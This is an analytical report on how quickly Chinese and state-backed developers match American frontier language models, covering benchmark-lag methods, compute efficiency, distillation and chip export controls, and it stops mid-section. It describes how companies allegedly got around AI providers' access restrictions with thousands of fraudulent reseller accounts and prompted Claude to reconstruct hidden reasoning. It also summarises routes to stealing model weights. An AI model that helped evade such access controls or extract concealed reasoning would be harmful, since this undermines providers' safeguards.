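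Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a government-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, led the joint team and trained the model on its own computing system, Cloud Brain II, according to PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*. *Pengcheng-PanGu*, a later article about the model by Zeng, Su and colleagues, lists the laboratory as an affiliation for four of its five authors. Huawei supplied the processors and the training software.

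France funded BLOOM, a language model built by BigScience, an open workshop of researchers from companies and universities. The AI company Hugging Face started the workshop with French public computing bodies, and French research agencies granted it time worth about $3.4 million on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. Only about three people did the core engineering, and the main one worked for Hugging Face. BigScience then published BLOOM's weights, so every other government could use the model too.

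GLM-130B came from Tsinghua University, and its project leader also worked at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored laboratory. In April 2022 Zhipu, a start-up whose models were close to the frontier in cyber skills by 2026, offered the university 768 A100 chips, and training on them began ten days later. The developers reported that their model beat GPT-3 by one, four and nine percentage points on three tests, though they had reason to choose tests that favoured it.

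A government could also apply for a model that someone else had trained. Meta gave OPT-175B's weights to researchers whose applications it approved, and Zhang and colleagues list people at government organizations among those who could apply. A ministry's scientists could therefore have had the model in 2022 without training one themselves.

### Whether any state built one alone

Cottier is 85 percent confident that companies helped develop every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years. In his account, each came from a company that did machine learning research and had more than $10 million, or from such a company working with a university, a state body or both. He thinks governments paid teams that already had the skill because they struggled to hire the right people, who could expect better pay, more freedom and less bureaucracy in industry.

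PanGu-α fits the claim, because Huawei took part and the model was trained with too little compute to meet Cottier's definition. It fits his explanation less well, because a state laboratory led the work and owned the computer. The Chinese government had gathered some of the necessary people and machines by 2021, but it still depended on a company for the chips and software.

The claim covers only models that the public knows about. Cottier thinks an intelligence agency could have run a secret project but has no evidence of one. His study also leaves out espionage and leaks. A security specialist at Anthropic could not recall a model being stolen, but pointed out that the people involved would have kept a theft quiet.

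Cottier's estimates are rough, and many span a factor of ten. He describes the database behind them as incomplete and its sources as not always the most reliable. He did most of the research between April and August 2022, so he had little time to see how people used the newest models.

He also studied only one kind of AI, and other kinds spread at different speeds. Groups with much smaller budgets matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 far sooner than anyone matched GPT-3. Cottier points out that one rival, Stable Diffusion, needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on chips up to six times as efficient, which would make it about 36 times cheaper to train. This supports his view that the cost of computing largely determines how long followers take, but it also means the 23 months for GPT-3 are a poor guide to cheaper systems.

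### Lag, money and organizational change

A company surpassed GPT-3 after seven months but did not publish until 19 months had passed. A Chinese state laboratory and its partners published a weaker model after 11 months. State-supported models about as good as GPT-3 followed after about 19 months in China and 26 months in France.

GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, and a follower's cost about $2 million two years later. Including experiments and failed runs, the totals were about $49 million and $6 million. France's share of the cost of BLOOM was about $3.4 million, which almost any government could afford.

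Building the models required little organizational change from governments, because companies and universities did most of the work. Cottier did not study whether armies or ministries put the models into regular use, so this case provides no estimate of how long that takes.

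## How many months Chinese models trail American ones

The first Chinese models about as good as GPT-3 came out roughly 19 months after it. Estimates of the gap since 2023, which all compare companies rather than states, run from a couple of weeks to 14 months. They vary partly because the gap widens with each American release and narrows with each Chinese one, and partly because they use different methods.

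### Reading a lag off Epoch AI's scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. A student's chance of answering a question depends on the student's ability and the question's difficulty, and a statistician can estimate both from a record of who answered what correctly. Epoch AI treats models as the students and benchmarks as the questions. As scaling01 explains, each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent, and a slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with ability:

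expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A single calculation then finds the model abilities that best predict all the test scores, so a model can have an overall score without taking every test. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, has a score of 150.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones on this scale by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. The gap was always between four and 14 months.

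The measured lag for a single model depends on the date it is counted from. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on July 25, 2025, scores 145.3, above the 144.0 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best American model that March. The first American model to score higher than Qwen3 was OpenAI's o3, at 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024, but released it only on April 16, 2025. Qwen3's lag is seven months counting from o3's announcement, a little over three counting from its release, and four counting from Gemini 2.5 Pro's release on March 25. Epoch AI reports no lag under four months, so it presumably did not count from o3's release.

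The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3 runs from 141.9 to 148.4. At the bottom of that range, Qwen3 would trail o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, and at the top it would beat o3. The lag of any one model is therefore a rough figure, and the three-year average is more reliable.

The gap widened after Qwen3. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 all came out between September and December 2025 and scored between 144.6 and 145.3, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November. By the end of the year, no Chinese model had matched o3, which had been released more than eight months earlier. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores as it adds test results, and by May 2026 it had raised DeepSeek-V3.2 to 146.5. American scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a revision of that size equals more than a month and a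 half of American progress.

### The American government's estimate

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests leading AI models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and put the model about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI uses a simpler version of the same theory and applies it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It leaves out the slope:

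probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. Its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) are e^(ability − difficulty). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

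DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same week, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of succeeding at a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of success, GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance, and if V4 Pro has a 20 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 76 percent chance. Each score has an error margin of 28 points, so the odds ratio could plausibly be from 10 to 16.

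To convert the gap in points into months, CAISI fitted separate straight lines to the scores of the strongest American and Chinese models over time, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The Chinese line is about eight months behind the American one. V4 Pro also performed much like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. If GPT-5 would score about 800, the best American models' odds of success rose about twelvefold in those eight months.

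DeepSeek's own estimate was a lag of three to six months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as good as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were only about two months old. CAISI's results show where the disagreement comes from:

| Test | Are the questions public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
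| SMT 2025 (a student mathematics contest) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Shown to few outsiders | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro nearly matches the American models on the public tests but is far behind on the other two. Five months earlier, CAISI found a similar pattern with Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 84 percent on GPQA against GPT-5's 87 and slightly beat GPT-5 on SMT, but solved 40 percent of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark where GPT-5 solved about 74 percent.

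### Objections to CAISI's method

Other researchers cannot easily combine CAISI's scores with their own. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle and colleagues, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Ihle and colleagues were reluctant to use CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 results because CAISI had not run the models in the same setting as the test's owners. Opus 4.6 scored 63 percent in CAISI's run and about 69 percent in the owners' run, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent in CAISI's and 85 percent in the owners'.

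CAISI acknowledges that it averages ARC-AGI-2 scores differently from the test's owners. It gave every model the same token budget and supporting software, so its comparisons between models should hold even if its absolute scores are too low. The two American models lost about six points each, which would not explain the 17-point gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

CAISI also has a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to make a Chinese model look bad, because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score, so it is unlikely that it was running the model badly. But the choice of tests still matters. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and two of them, cyber security and abstract reasoning, contain one test each. V4 Pro did badly on both tests, which together carry two-fifths of the weight. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished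 test, so outsiders cannot check it. An equally defensible selection might have shortened the estimated lag by a month or two.

### Why the percentage gaps look so small

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. According to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, down from 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 percent in March and called it "effectively closed".

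These percentages are compatible with a lag of many months. Scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 are three percentage points apart on the SMT mathematics contest, although their odds differ twelvefold overall. Percentages of an index also depend on where its zero lies. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 5 percent of the leading score, but it is also the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

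Points convert into months only roughly. At 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months, but Epoch AI puts the average lag of those open-weight models at four months. The difference probably arises because American scores rise in steps. They stayed near 150 from August to mid-November 2025, then jumped to 153.5 with Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, eight months after American models first reached roughly that level and five months after they passed it, so either number fairly describes its lag.

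Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and has been two to three months behind since, but he gave no calculation. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, told the same paper that Chinese models were comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and using tools, which matches CAISI's measurements.

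### Public tests and private ones

A developer can raise a model's score on a public test without improving the model much, because the questions may end up in the training data or the developer may train the model on similar ones. Ihle and colleagues tried to measure this effect with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, they set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between when a closed model first crossed each threshold and when an open-weight model did. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

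In early 2026, the open-weight models trailed by four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. When Ihle and colleagues used only Chinese models, the results hardly changed for the period since July 2024. Before then, the Chinese models were further behind than open-weight models in general.

Their estimate of the gap on private tests may be too high. OpenAI paid for one of these tests, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host lowers the score. However, developers everywhere train on the kinds of tasks that appear in benchmarks. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap in ordinary work is larger than in any test, because the big closed laboratories have more business customers and more feedback from real use.

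A second comparison comes from the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and it ranked fourth in the world on the index, three points behind the leader. Franzen (2026) noted in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index that gives 60 percent of the weight to tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro scored 46, GPT-6 Astra 57 and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 58. The new version widened K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader from three points to 12, although the models had not changed.

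Private questions may not explain all of that, because the firm also added harder scientific and programming tasks and removed three older tests. The result still agrees with the findings of CAISI and of Ihle and colleagues that Chinese models do better on public tests than on private ones.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

The dispute was most intense in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China trailed by six to 12 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" and, according to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, thought K3 had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight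 months. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time.

K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. It also came first in a ranking where people vote on web pages built by models. Using only the index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

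K3 was much weaker elsewhere. The Decoder reported that it solved about 39 percent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90 percent. A joint British and American government test found its cyber skills significantly below those of the newest American models. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks with tools, and scaling01 points out that the list included no cyber security, chemistry or biology and hardly any serious mathematics.

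Using Epoch AI's method and the first available results, scaling01 estimated K3's score at 155.5, with a likely range of 153.9 to 158.2. That score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex of February 2026 and GPT-5.4 Pro of March, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Smooth trend lines through all the leading models gave 6.1 months. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the lag at four months or more, with a best guess of six. K3 had reached the frontier in building web pages and a few other kinds of programming, but China had not caught up overall.

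### Models that companies have not released

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 estimated from Anthropic's own figures that Mythos Preview would score about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, more than five points above K3.

Including it leaves K3's lag unchanged, because American models passed K3's level in the spring. It does affect how long Chinese developers will need to reach the best American model. If both countries stay on their trend lines, Chinese models would reach 161 around March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic's announcement, with a range of about nine to 14 months. American laboratories also spend longer on safety testing before release, which scaling01 thinks could add another month to the true gap.

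### Whether the lag is shrinking

| Date | Chinese model | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Various | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | About 4 months | Thresholds that o1-preview had crossed, from Ihle and colleagues |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | More than 8 months | Epoch AI's scores, counting from o3's release |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 5 to 8 months | Epoch AI's scores |
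| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4 to 6 months | scaling01, using Epoch AI's method |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months | Artificial Analysis' Progress Index |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Very roughly 6 months | Points on Artificial Analysis' new index |

The October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), which reported that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an unnamed American model. It is weak evidence about the overall lag because it compares only one pair of models.

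OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, gained five points on GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked higher, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). K3.1 Pro, at 46, was then about 16 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's five-point gain took about two months, and at that pace 16 points is about six months. This estimate is crude because it relies on one company's progress between two releases.

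The timing of releases explains much of the movement in the measured gap. She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a Chinese column on whether K3.1 Pro had restored the reputation of Chinese models, noted that Chinese developers had released only small, cheap models since late July. During the same weeks OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released major new ones. The measured gap would have been unusually small in mid-July and unusually large in mid-October.

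Chinese models' lag behind American ones was longest before 2025. It fell to about four months with DeepSeek R1 and has since varied between roughly three and nine months, with no clear trend. Ihle and colleagues found that it grew between January 2025 and the spring of 2026 on both public and private tests, but K3 and K3.1 Pro later reversed some of that growth. The lag since R1 is best described as steady, though the evidence is too noisy to rule out a slow rise or fall.

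A steady lag in months can mean a growing difference in ability. Before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score on Epoch AI's scale rose by about 6 points a year, and since then it has risen by 14. A seven-month lag used to mean a difference of three to four points and now means about eight. A government that relies on Chinese models is probably fewer months behind than it was before 2025, but each month now represents more than twice the difference in score.

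### Lag, money and organizational change

Chinese companies' best models trailed the best American ones by about four to eight months in 2026. The estimate is closer to eight months on private tests and closer to four on public ones. Many of these models are open-weight, so other governments were behind by almost the same amount. Moonshot, for instance, published K3.1 Pro's weights twelve days after announcing the model.

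The benchmarks do not measure what the developers spent. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheap to use, at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens.

Chinese companies did the work of matching American models on benchmarks, so the state did not have to reorganize. The scores also don't show whether any ministry or army unit used the models.

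## How Chinese developers stay close with less computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Yet the best Chinese models trailed American ones by only about four to eight months in 2026.

That is surprisingly little, given how fast training compute grows. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth at fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. If ability depended on training compute alone, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be level with the leader of t years ago, where

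5^t = 10, so t = log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute should lag by 20 months. The measured lag is four to eight months. At fivefold growth, a four-month lag would mean the leader has about 1.7 times as much compute, and an eight-month lag about 2.9 times as much. Other advantages must therefore make up the remaining factor of roughly 3.4 to 5.8.

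The comparison itself explains some of this, because MiniMax and Zhipu are small companies, while the published lag uses whichever Chinese model is best on the day. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), Mehran Gul counts dozens of Chinese firms that build competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so one firm's failed training run hardly affects the lag. But the tenfold gap also appears between individual models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. R1 still matched o1-preview on several benchmarks about four months after o1-preview's release.

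### Copying methods

Trailing developers can copy a new method quickly. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

Ho doubts that this closes a tenfold gap, because American laboratories read Chinese papers too, and if both sides adopt the same improvement, the ratio between them stays at ten. Ho is right about the ratio, but shared methods still shorten the lag in months. A follower with a tenth of today's compute and today's methods does better than the leader did with the same compute and older methods. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, which is close to Epoch AI's past estimates, the equation becomes (5 × 3)^t = 10, and the expected lag falls from 17 months to about ten.

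Ten months is a best case, because it assumes that followers learn everything immediately. A new training run might take three months, and finding out which ideas work takes longer. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. Even in the best case, Chinese developers need a further advantage of 1.6 to four times to cut the lag to four to eight months.

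### DeepSeek's efficiency and its cost figures

Chinese developers stay close partly through engineering that saves computing power. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for each token. V3 also stores a compressed record of the text it has already read, which saves memory. For the reasoning stage, DeepSeek used GRPO, a training method that needs relatively little computing power. The model writes several answers to a question and learns from how each compares with the others.

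DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 put V3's training cost at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said this excludes earlier research and experiments, and the figure also leaves out salaries. All the computing for GPT-3 cost about four times as much as its final training run, so V3's total cost was probably several times $5.6 million. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which covers only that stage.

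A shortage of chips may encourage such inventions. A laboratory with few chips gains more from a risky design that saves computing power, while one about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has more to lose if the design fails. But the leaders can run more experiments, and the biggest advances of the past decade, including the transformer design and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so its rivals can use them.

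### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible next word. Customers of a hosted model see only its text, so Chinese developers use a simpler version. They send the teacher many questions, discard the bad answers, and train their own model to predict the good ones word by word.

Training a model on a teacher model's reasoning can improve it much more than training on final answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this on a model with three billion parameters. Training on questions and final answers raised its score on school mathematics problems from 0.8 to 3.4 percent. Training on reasoning written by small commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google raised it to between 52 and 55 percent. On a harder set of problems, the model scored 11 percent after training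 on final answers and 12 to 16 percent after training on reasoning. The starting scores are so low that some of the gain probably comes from the model learning to write out steps.

American companies hide much of their models' reasoning, and distillers try to recover it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's staff gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the thinking that could have led to them.

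Training on another model's answers can take few examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

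### What American companies alleged in 2026

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports. Later that month Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused people linked to Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, in a letter to two senators that The Standard describes. The last column below assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the range that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

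| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, use of tools, computer vision | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, use of tools | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, long tasks | 288 to 720 billion |

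The counts come from Anthropic, which traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The companies bought access through resellers who spread requests over many accounts, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Anthropic responded with software that detects suspicious patterns, stricter identity checks on the kinds of account resellers abused most, and warnings to other laboratories. It is also trying to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

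The American government took up the complaint in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, issued a memo about "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns, Axios reports. In a joint advisory published on September 8, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency traced the practice back to at least late 2024 and judged that it had happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

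### What China answered

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu did not immediately respond to the Associated Press about the September advisory. The Chinese government has responded instead. In July, its Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September, the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese firms for it, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July, where they told the US Commerce Department that they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, AsiaOne reports, but they made no concrete commitment.

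*Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that, in a dispute over Kimi K3, Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest public model. According to Wallstreetcn, Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by training a frontier model in 15 days.

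Xia's dates are doubtful. eWeek reports that Anthropic's model came under restrictions on June 12, so it existed well before July, but it was less than six weeks old when K3 appeared. That left little time to collect answers, train on them and test the result. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's February complaint, which concerned older versions of Claude, is much more plausible.

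### How much ability distillation transfers

Chinese developers can collect enough model output to train on. DeepSeek needed only about four billion tokens of R1's output to train a family of smaller models, and Lambert's team fine-tuned Olmo 3, a fully open American model, on 20 billion tokens. MiniMax and Alibaba may have collected many times that. But Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would hardly have affected its next model.

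Ho estimates, from loosely comparable cases, that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar ability with several times less compute. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training recipe. The smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output kept much of its skill at mathematics but less of its knowledge. R1 scored 97 percent on a set of mathematics problems and 72 percent on graduate-level science questions, while a model with seven billion parameters trained on its output scored 93 and 49 percent.

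A threefold saving would be worth about eight months by the simple arithmetic above, or five if both sides share their methods. Several people who follow Chinese laboratories think the real figure is lower. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that frontier models' outputs help a developer get started on reasoning, but disputes that they are the main driver of Chinese progress. Lambert explains that their share is shrinking because the best models now get more of their ability from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to its scores on tasks it attempts. Most of the computing in that stage goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace them.

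An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Benchmark scores do not settle the question. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, estimates in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's scale fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. American agencies say Chinese companies were distilling on an industrial scale during the year the gap widened. Distillation may have kept the gap from widening further, but it was not enough to keep Chinese models as close as R1 had brought them.

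Distillation therefore probably saves a typical Chinese laboratory a few months. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that cutting it off would set laboratories back temporarily, with independent start-ups hurt most because large technology companies have plenty of data of their own.

### People, state money and electricity

China has enough skilled researchers to use these methods, which many countries do not. Lambert thinks Chinese and Western laboratories have very similar access to talent. The United States still attracts many of the best researchers. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Those who return bring unwritten knowledge, but so do people who move to American laboratories. Talent therefore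 better explains why China can follow so closely than how it makes up for missing chips.

State money helps some developers more than others. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and state funds and subsidized computing support several leading companies. DeepSeek began as a side project of a hedge fund, so state funding was not necessary for success. Extra money also does not easily buy more computing when chips are scarce. Lambert points out that distillation appeals to companies with more funding than they can spend on chips, because an account with an American company in effect lets them rent its computing.

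Even free electricity would lower the cost of training by only around 5 percent. An H800 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That is about a twentieth of the $2 hourly rent in DeepSeek's calculation. Plentiful power would matter more to a country that had enough chips to fill very large data centers.

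### Theft of models and secrets

Stealing a model's weights would save a state nearly all the work of developing the model. The best-documented thefts and leaks have been smaller. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them into supercomputers. These would help a follower build computers, but they contained no model.

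*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees and compromising the hardware supply chain. It defines five levels of security and concludes that no laboratory could yet reach the highest, which would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. These findings are not evidence that any state has stolen weights.

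Benchmarks offer a little evidence that Chinese companies have not released stolen frontier weights. A model built on stolen weights would show almost no lag, but Chinese models trail by about eight months on private tests. The American agencies' September accusation also concerned harvested answers, not copied weights. However, benchmarks would miss a model that a state had stolen and kept secret.

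### Whether followers can only follow

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Distillation alone cannot advance the frontier. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that too much of it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer combines distillation with its own training. Lambert's example is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which for a time was better than the larger Opus model and, in Lambert's view, owed much of its skill to distillation from Opus. Chinese developers can also learn from several teachers at once and add their own reinforcement learning. K3 was briefly the best model in the world at building web pages. In turn, prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models,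 as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

Bessent's argument is strongest if the leading companies stop selling access to their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A follower then has to wait for a public release or do the research itself. Frontier companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research. Ho thinks this could widen the gap within a few years even if the difference in computing stays the same.

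A state can still gain a great deal by following the leaders. Its companies end up with models that foreign suppliers cannot withdraw, and its engineers keep the skill of training them even if the American source disappears. If armed forces need years to put a new model into regular use, as the historical cases suggest, starting with one that is six months old puts them at little disadvantage. The delay matters more in tasks where the first user wins, such as finding a flaw in an enemy's software before anyone repairs it.

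### Lag, money and organizational change

With a tenfold shortage of computing power, Chinese developers should have lagged by about 17 months, but the actual lag in 2026 was four to eight months. Shared methods probably account for the largest part of the difference. Without distillation, the lag might be a few months longer.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million and the reasoning stage of R1 another $0.3 million, but the whole program cost several times more.

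Chinese companies hired the researchers, ran the experiments and collected the American models' answers. The state supplied money and encouragement, and did not have to reorganize itself for any of this.

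## What American export controls on chips changed

Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones partly because they have less money and partly because US export controls have restricted their access to the best chips since October 2022. These controls require a government license to send listed goods to listed countries or companies. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for chips and has revised them almost every year.

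Factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but the American rules still cover those chips because BIS claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology, software or tools. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied to chips that met two conditions at once. The chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, and it had to reach 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic speed that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP):

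TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. From October 21, 2022, a seller needed a license to send one to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse the application. The same rule restricted the machines that make advanced chips.

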